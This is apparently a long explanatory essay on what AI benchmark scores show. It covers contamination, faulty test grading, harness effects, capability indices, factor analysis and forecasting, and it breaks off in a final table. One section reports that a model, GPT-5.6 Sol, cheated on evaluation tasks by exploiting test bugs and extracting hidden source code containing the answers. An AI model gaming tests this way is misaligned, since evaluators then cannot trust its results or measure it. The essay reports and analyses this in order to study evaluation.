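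Their definition of prediction is also narrower than the usual one, which would count success on new images from the first hospital because nobody used those images to develop the network. Such success is like an epicycle scheme's success in predicting future eclipses. It is good evidence that the network will work on more images from that hospital, but weaker evidence that it can recognise cancer in images from elsewhere.

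### Other explanations of a score

Mill would have asked what else could have produced the score. The table lists the main possibilities and, for each, a comparison that would help distinguish it from the system's real ability.

| Score | Rival explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | The system saw the questions or answers in training | New questions of the same kind and difficulty |
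| **High** | A shortcut happens to work on these questions | Questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| **High** | The scoring accepts wrong or incomplete answers | The same answers, checked by experts |
| **High** | The system found hidden answers or exploited a bug | The same tasks with the loophole closed |
| **Low** | The scoring rejects correct answers | The rejected answers, checked by experts |
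| **Low** | The prompt, tools or settings got in the way | The same system and tasks with a better set-up |

Each comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, as Mill's Method of Difference requires. How much a comparison matters depends on how likely the rival explanation is. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system can do a certain kind of task, and a 90% chance that it will score highly if it can. If a system without the ability would score highly only 10% of the time, a high score raises the probability that the system has the ability to 90%. If contamination is so common that a system without the ability would score highly 60% of the time, the same score raises the probability only to 60%.

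### A new test to match an old one

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checks for contamination by comparing GSM8K with GSM1k, a new test written to match it. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models, and the researchers kept 1,205 that passed their checks and matched GSM8K in the size of the answers.

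Lower scores on the new GSM1k problems would not show contamination if those problems were harder, so the researchers tested whether they were. They showed people four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems in the same time. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both tests.

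Some models from 2024 scored up to 8% lower on the new GSM1k problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to show larger drops, as we would expect if the models had partly memorised those problems. But the leading models showed little or no drop, and even models with large drops could solve many new problems. For example, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the problems.

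The leading models may have done well because their developers removed the test problems from the training data, or because the models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Among the models from the French company Mistral, only the largest showed no drop, and the company seems unlikely to have taken special care with the data for that one alone. So contamination makes a score weaker evidence of an ability, but it does not show that the ability is missing. Because the twin test contains the same sort of problem as the original, success on it is much stronger evidence that a model can solve word problems than that it can reason mathematically in general.

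### When correct programs fail and incomplete ones pass

In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, an AI system has to change the code of a public software project to fix a real problem. Automatic tests that the system cannot see then check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

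The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, all of which o3 had done badly on. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a better system had little room to score higher.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but measuring how much that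 raised their scores would require a matching set of new tasks, like GSM1k.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated process with human supervision flagged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken and human reviewers flagged 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

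The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the top system must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have been deserved, since a vague task can sometimes still be solved. Others may have come from lenient tests, lucky guesses about what the tests required, or copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

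### The same model with different software

The prompts and software around a model can also lower its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for one model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when it becomes long.

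| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each row compares the same model at the same setting on the same games, so the harness is the obvious explanation for the difference in scores. The adapter gives the model better access to its own earlier work, not to the answers, so the higher scores are better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do under suitable conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every model, which is a reason to prefer it when comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses.

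Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra therefore did much better than Sol on the same harness, but part of the gap between 99.9% and 7.8% came from the difference in harnesses.

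The Standard harness had also lowered Sol's score. It discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept this reasoning and condensed long records. OpenAI had an interest in finding a fault in the test rather than in its model, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

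Even a score of 99.9% gives limited support to a claim of general ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many other problems. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### When the system exploits the test

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, could not settle on a score for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

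METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that it can complete half the time. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The result for Sol depended on how METR treated the cheating:

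| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave out those attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How we count cheating can greatly change a system's success rate. Suppose a system makes 20 attempts at long tasks, completing 6 honestly, failing 8 and cheating on the other 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 43% if we exclude those attempts. We can't tell from the six attempts on which it cheated whether it could have done the tasks honestly.

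METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense as a scoring rule. As an estimate of capability, though, it assumes that the system would have failed without cheating. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, it is wrong to count an attempt as a failure if the system wasn't "trying" to do the task as intended. But counting cheating as success credits the system for exploiting tests, which is a different ability from writing the software. Leaving those attempts out avoids both mistakes but removes the results for several of the most informative long tasks. Even after METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

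According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic, at 11.3 hours. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The most useful comparison would come from closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help too.

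METR did not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

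## Can agreement among existing test results establish a capability?

A high score on a single test may have explanations other than capability, such as leaked questions or faulty scoring. A fault in one test need not affect the others, so good results on many tests seem to be stronger evidence of a capability. Researchers often go further and infer a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that would account for the scores on all the tests. Psychologists do the same when they infer a person's intelligence from a set of test results.

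### One ability from several scores

The usual formula comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who have taken different exams. It gives each system an ability, and each test a difficulty and a slope:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. On a test with a steep slope, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score.

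Suppose a system scores 73% on a test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A score of 73% means that slope × (ability − difficulty) is about 1, so the system's ability is about 1. Suppose it also scores 73% on a second test, with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. Then 2 × (ability − 0.5) is about 1, so the ability is again about 1, and the two tests agree. If the system had scored 50% on the second test, that result would have implied an ability of 0.5, and the tests would have disagreed.

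We can now work out how the system should do on a third test with a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 2. For this test, x is 1.5 × (1 − 2), or −1.5, so the chance of success is about 18%.

If we had only one system's scores, their agreement would mean nothing, because the difficulties and slopes are free parameters that we could choose to make any two scores imply the same ability. Researchers therefore estimate these parameters from the scores of many systems. The same values then have to suit every system, so the formula can fail to fit.

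### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the team work at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. They estimated 253 numbers, about one for every five scores: an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, minus two that they fixed to set the scale.

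Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

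In Ho and colleagues' fitting and cross-validation results, the formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is a good fit, but some of it was easy to achieve, because any formula that gives each benchmark its own difficulty will capture the fact that models score higher on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, whether or not they have a single ability. A different formula, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted just as well.

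The abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated also accounted for about 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale, which they had not used to estimate those abilities. This looks a little like consilience, since a time horizon measures task length rather than the percentage of correct answers. But newer models have both higher abilities and longer time horizons, and two quantities that rise together over time will correlate to some extent even if nothing else connects them.

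Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index also reflects any faults in the benchmarks, and its value depends on which ones Epoch AI includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much without revealing anything new about the models.

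A low value on the index does not rule out a particular capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field.

### How strong is the common factor?

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests. If systems that do well on one test usually do well on the others, a single underlying factor may account for much of the variation in their scores. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 tests, compared with 40% to 50% typically found in human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

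These figures depend heavily on which models and tests the researchers include. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. When he used four benchmarks and divided the models by release date, the figure was 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The fall might mean that models were becoming more specialised, but it is weak evidence because the last group contained just four models.

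The number of factors varies across analyses too. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, mentions one earlier analysis that found three and another that found eight. The two analyses differed in their models, tests and rules for deciding how many factors to keep.

We would expect a large common factor if language models had one general ability, but also if the tests were very similar. Ilić and Gignac thought that similarity between tests might have inflated their figure, and they declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a related criticism of the Epoch index, that it measures a tendency to score high on benchmarks rather than capability.

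### Do the benchmarks differ in kind?

Agreement between benchmarks, like agreement between Perrin's measurements, counts for more when they are independent. Benchmarks are less independent than their range of subjects, which includes coding, mathematics and geography, suggests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

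Part of the reason is that developers have improved their models at many things at once. Suppose that skill at chess and skill at translating Latin are unrelated, but developers work on both. The average score on each is 20% in the first year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third, and models typically differ from their year's average by 10 points. Within any one year, a model's chess score doesn't help predict its Latin score. But across all three years, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.86. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that on real benchmarks, too, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

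Zhu tried to measure this effect with scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Ninety-six configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks he used. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, so some models appear more than once. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between configurations on that factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to about 60%.

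This leaves a strong common factor that dates do not explain. The part that Zhu removed may also have been real. If models have a general ability that developers have steadily improved, it will correlate with date, so removing the effect of date will also remove some of the effect of that ability.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed an older leaderboard and concluded that its dominant factor was probably a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

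Benchmarks can also share faults. Developers train most language models on overlapping internet text, so contamination can raise a model's scores on several benchmarks at once. Developers may also train their models for the tests whose results they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. That difference could easily be due to chance, so this kind of training is probably not the main source of the agreement.

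The 59 benchmarks in the Epoch index are less varied than one might expect from so many. They include two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Nearly all set a well-defined task with an answer that someone can score. As with Perrin's thirteen values, it would be safer to count families of tests, although there is no agreed way to sort tests into families.

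### Thomson's dice

Even if the tests shared no faults, their correlations would not show that a single ability causes them. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence was the cause. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the same pattern can arise without a general intelligence.

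A small version of his argument needs only three tests. The score on each test is the sum of two dice, and we throw all the dice again for each person. There are two ways to arrange them:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One die common to all tests** | Red + white | Red + blue | Red + green |
| **No die common to all tests** | White + blue | Blue + green | Green + white |

In the first arrangement the red die acts as a general ability, since a high throw raises all three scores. In the second, no die affects more than two tests. But in both arrangements every pair of tests has one die in common, and the correlation between any two tests is the same:

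correlation = number of shared dice ÷ √(dice in one test × dice in the other) = 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.5

Someone who saw only the correlations could not tell which arrangement had produced them.

Thomson's own experiment had ten tests and 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each. The other 36 were shared, mostly by two, three or four tests and never by more than five. Thomson and his students threw the dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's calculation to the scores. A result close to 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor. They got an average of 1.04, although Thomson had designed the experiment to have no general factor.

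Thomson had chosen the overlaps carefully, and most arrangements of dice would not have imitated a general factor so well. He wrote that general ability might still exist, but that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish it from overlapping factors. In a later version of his theory, each test draws on a sample of many small mental "bonds". *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that this theory and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, though they imply radically different things about how the brain works.

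This is underdetermination, and resolving it takes a different kind of evidence. In *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, Willerman and Bailey (1987) cited evidence that some abilities are anatomically or functionally independent of one another, and concluded that Thomson's theory was probably wrong. Even if they were right about people, their evidence concerns human brains, so it cannot settle the question for language models.

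Every pair of tests given to a language model could require some shared skill, even if no single skill is needed for all of the tests. For example, a coding test and a law exam both require the model to follow instructions and keep track of a long text, while the law exam and a history test both require it to recall facts.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a third possibility, in which the skills do not overlap, but developers improve each one separately because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations.

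Epoch AI found a slight reason to favour the contingent explanation. Its data showed a general factor, which accounted for about half the variation, and a much weaker second factor. Models that scored high on the second factor were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the second factor was only just distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI did not consider it strong evidence. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

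### An ability that no test has touched

For many purposes it doesn't matter which explanation is right. Under all three, a model's results on earlier coding tests are good evidence of how it will do on another coding test. The choice between them matters when we want to infer an ability that nobody has tested.

Suppose someone adds a fourth test to the dice example. If it uses the red die and a new one, its correlation with each of the first three tests in the first arrangement is 0.5. If it uses two new dice, it doesn't correlate with any of them. We can't infer from the first three sets of scores which dice the fourth test will use. As with Hesse's untested laws, we need a separate reason to think that the new task depends on the same skills as the old ones.

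There is already some evidence in the existing scores that one number doesn't fully summarize them. Zhu held back one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted modestly better than one with the most accurate statistical methods, but one factor did better with another family of methods.

Epoch AI has suggested a more direct test: find a benchmark of something unusual, make sure that no model has seen it, and check whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what developers used in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Even so, by August 2026 models had improved at puzzles from a game whose identity Epoch AI keeps secret, and on one benchmark they programmed nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These results count against the idea that models can do only what developers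 have specifically trained them to do.

But both tasks resemble things that developers do train models for, and Epoch AI says it is less clear how well abilities carry over to tasks further from the training data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so the two can't share a single scale of difficulty. Someone who inferred a model's weakest abilities from its strongest, as we might with a person, would get these cases wrong.

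### When programmers review the code

Benchmarks can agree with one another and still differ from other evidence. A coding benchmark's automatic tests are meant to show whether a program works, but people who maintain software also care whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

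The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four developers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. METR got this result after allowing for disagreement among maintainers about what to accept. If the same proportion held across the whole benchmark, a model with a score of 60% would have produced an acceptable change for only about 30% of the tasks.

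METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had no chance to revise rejected changes, as a human programmer can. They also dated from between mid-2024 and late 2025, so newer ones might do better. But finding the problem took a different kind of evidence, because coding benchmarks that all relied on automatic tests would have accepted the same kind of flawed work, however many there were.

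### Biology questions and laboratory work

The gap between benchmarks and other evidence was wider in biology. By 2025 the best language models outperformed experts on several kinds of biology benchmark, including tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. Some researchers and policy experts worried that novices could use the models to acquire dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether the models helped novices in a laboratory.

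Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without help from AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have differed only by chance in everything except that help, so this comparison is close to Mill's Method of Difference. Hong and colleagues also registered their plans in advance and had the results judged independently, which left them little room to fit their conclusions to the data.

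The trial gives no sign that AI help made people more likely to finish the task, but it can't rule out a useful benefit. Very few people finished in either group, which makes a difference hard to detect. If AI help doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Counting only people who finished also leaves out anyone who got further with AI help but didn't finish.

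The trial's result is also consistent with the benchmark scores being accurate. The scores were good evidence that a model could answer questions about laboratory work, but much weaker evidence that it could enable a beginner to do the work. To benefit from a model's answers, a novice has to ask the right questions, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand, and a benchmark tests none of these skills. An expert might have got more out of the same models.

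The trial tested models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for those available in late 2026. The older models also had high benchmark scores, so it would take another trial, not just higher scores, to show that newer models give novices more help.

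## What does a correct forecast of an unseen test result add?

Anyone who trusted the biology benchmarks in 2025 could have forecast that AI help would improve novices' laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not support that forecast. A forecast can fail in a way that an explanation of known scores cannot, so a correct forecast seems to deserve extra credit. How much depends on what the forecaster committed to and how likely the result was anyway.

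### What makes a forecast a strong test

A forecaster has to fix both the forecast and the rules for judging it before anyone knows the result. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, takes some scores from developers' own announcements and others from an independent company's run of SWE-bench Verified. Scores from different sources can differ, so a forecaster who could choose between them afterwards would have two chances of being right.

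The forecast also has to be precise enough to fail. Suppose someone who believes that a single general ability drives a model's scores uses older tests to forecast its score on a new one. They give an 80% chance to a score between 78% and 80%. A rival thinks the old scores don't help predict the new one, and that every whole number from 61% to 90% is equally likely. The rival therefore gives the same range a 10% chance, so a score in that range multiplies the odds in favour of the general-ability hypothesis by eight. If the forecast had been "more than 60%", both would have been certain of it, and the result would not have helped us choose between them.

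A correct forecast that a model will score 79% is less impressive if the model also scored 79% last year. A strong forecast has to be more accurate than one made by repeating last year's score or extending a straight line through recent scores.

The new tasks should also differ from the ones the forecast was based on. Astronomers could predict eclipses with a wrong theory of the heavens, and a forecast of a model's score on another set of school arithmetic problems could likewise be right even if the theory behind it is wrong. We need to know how many other forecasts were made too, because if there are enough of them, one will be right by luck.

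When an AI system already exists, a forecaster only has to judge how it will do on tasks nobody has given it. If the system doesn't exist yet, the forecaster must also guess what developers will build, how soon, and what they will train it to do.

### Predicting which questions a model will get right

An average score is a poor guide to individual questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but using that figure to forecast every result would assign the easiest and hardest questions the same chance of success. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to forecast the result on each question from what it demands.

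They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring any further skill. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

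OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings closely matched the consensus ratings of five people.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level, and found the level at which it would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding enough level-5 questions would pull that average below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of questions. Each estimate uses only one model's results, so adding other models doesn't change it, unlike the latent abilities in the Epoch index.

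Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can explain why the model fails. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

The researchers made the forecasts with a more flexible method than this comparison. For each model, they trained a separate predictor on the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. Given the ratings of a new question, the predictor returns the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

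To make the test hard, they left whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, out of the predictors' training data. For comparison, they also trained two other predictors that used the wording of the questions instead of the ratings. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used numerical summaries of the words. A predictor's score is how often it gave a higher probability of success to a random question that the tested model got right than to a random question that the model got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

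| Questions to predict | From ratings of demands | From the text, by a language model | From summaries of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New questions from familiar tasks** | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| **Unfamiliar tasks** | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| **Unfamiliar benchmarks** | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

A forecaster who knew only the model's average score would score 0.5 in every row, since the average gives every question the same probability. On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than a language model reading the questions. They did better only on unfamiliar benchmarks, probably because the text-based predictors had learned features peculiar to the benchmarks they had seen. On the unfamiliar ones, the probabilities based on ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

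These averages include almost no gain from rating the demands for o1, the strongest of the 15 models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, forecasts from the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for the language model's forecasts. For o1, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so the method would need harder questions to forecast their failures.

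AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press release about the version of the study published in *Nature*, puts the accuracy of the forecasts on new tasks at around 90%. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline. In the 2025 version, o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success for o1 would have been right 84% of the time.

Even a very good score would not show that the models have 18 separate abilities. The predictors never used the ability estimates, only the ratings of the questions, and six of the scales did almost as well as the full set. The ability estimates do explain results that had seemed to conflict, which is a separate point in their favor. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, researchers disagreed about whether AI can reason because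 their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

All the answers existed before the researchers tested their predictors. They are still use-novel if the researchers held them back and nobody adjusted the scales or the method after seeing how the predictions turned out. Outsiders have to trust that nobody did, but researchers can remove this doubt by publishing a forecast before the results exist.

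### Forecasting models that nobody has built

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) contains such forecasts. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, usually the amount of computing. Researchers normally find one by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. The paper instead uses about 100 models that others had already trained.

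Their method connects easy tests to hard ones through a few summary numbers. Across 77 models and eight standard benchmarks, they found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family of similar models, these numbers rose steadily each time computing power was multiplied by a fixed factor, though some families gained more from the same computing power than others. An S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory, then converts the three numbers into a chance of success on a harder task.

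The S-shape explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing adds 2 to x in the formula chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). If x starts at −3, the chance of success goes from 5% to 27%, then 73%, then 95%. Someone who had seen only the models at 5% and 73% might think the second had acquired a new ability, even though x had risen steadily.

Ruan and colleagues first tested their formulas on existing models. They fitted the formulas to 47 models trained with relatively little computing power and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's score on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

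In May 2024 the team published its formulas and promised to check them against future models. By September it had collected 20 new ones, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had used far more computing than the models used to fit the formulas. The team judged the forecasts "reasonable" overall and more accurate than forecasts based on computing alone, but "a bit off" for arithmetic problems with a plain prompt. Although the team was assessing its own forecasts, it could not have fitted the formulas to models that did not yet exist, so this test is stronger evidence than the tests on existing models.

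Each forecast required the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks. In May, the formulas could therefore be used to predict how well a model with given scores on easy tests would do on harder ones, but not how good September's models would be.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores that models would reach by given dates. They started with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, a model gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The researchers fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, and an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. To forecast a score for January 2026, they read the expected rating off the line and used the curve to convert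 it into a score.

Before choosing this method, they compared it with five others by fitting each to older models and predicting newer ones. The chosen method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date. Replacing the rating with a common factor from several benchmarks lowered the error to 8.2 points, but ratings were available for more models. When they started from computing instead of the date, however, going through the ratings raised the error from 11.9 points to 19.7. They had few leading models to test on, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

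A model's score depends on the software around it, which complicates any such forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software, and 62.2% with the best public software. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026 of 54% with simple software and 87% for the best agents.

### How dated forecasts turned out

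When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the highest reported score was 80.9%. The forecast of 87% for the best agents was therefore at least 6 points too high. The forecast of 54% can't be checked against a public leaderboard, because it was for models running in simple software like the team's.

Several other sources let us compare expectations with results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the median answers from a survey of forecasters against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports how well specialists and people with excellent forecasting records had predicted results on three older benchmarks.

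The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for some of these tasks. AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one.

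| Source | Forecast or trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025** | 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 | At least 6 points too high |
| **Survey reported by Epoch AI** | RE-Bench (AI research) and FrontierMath in 2025 | About right |
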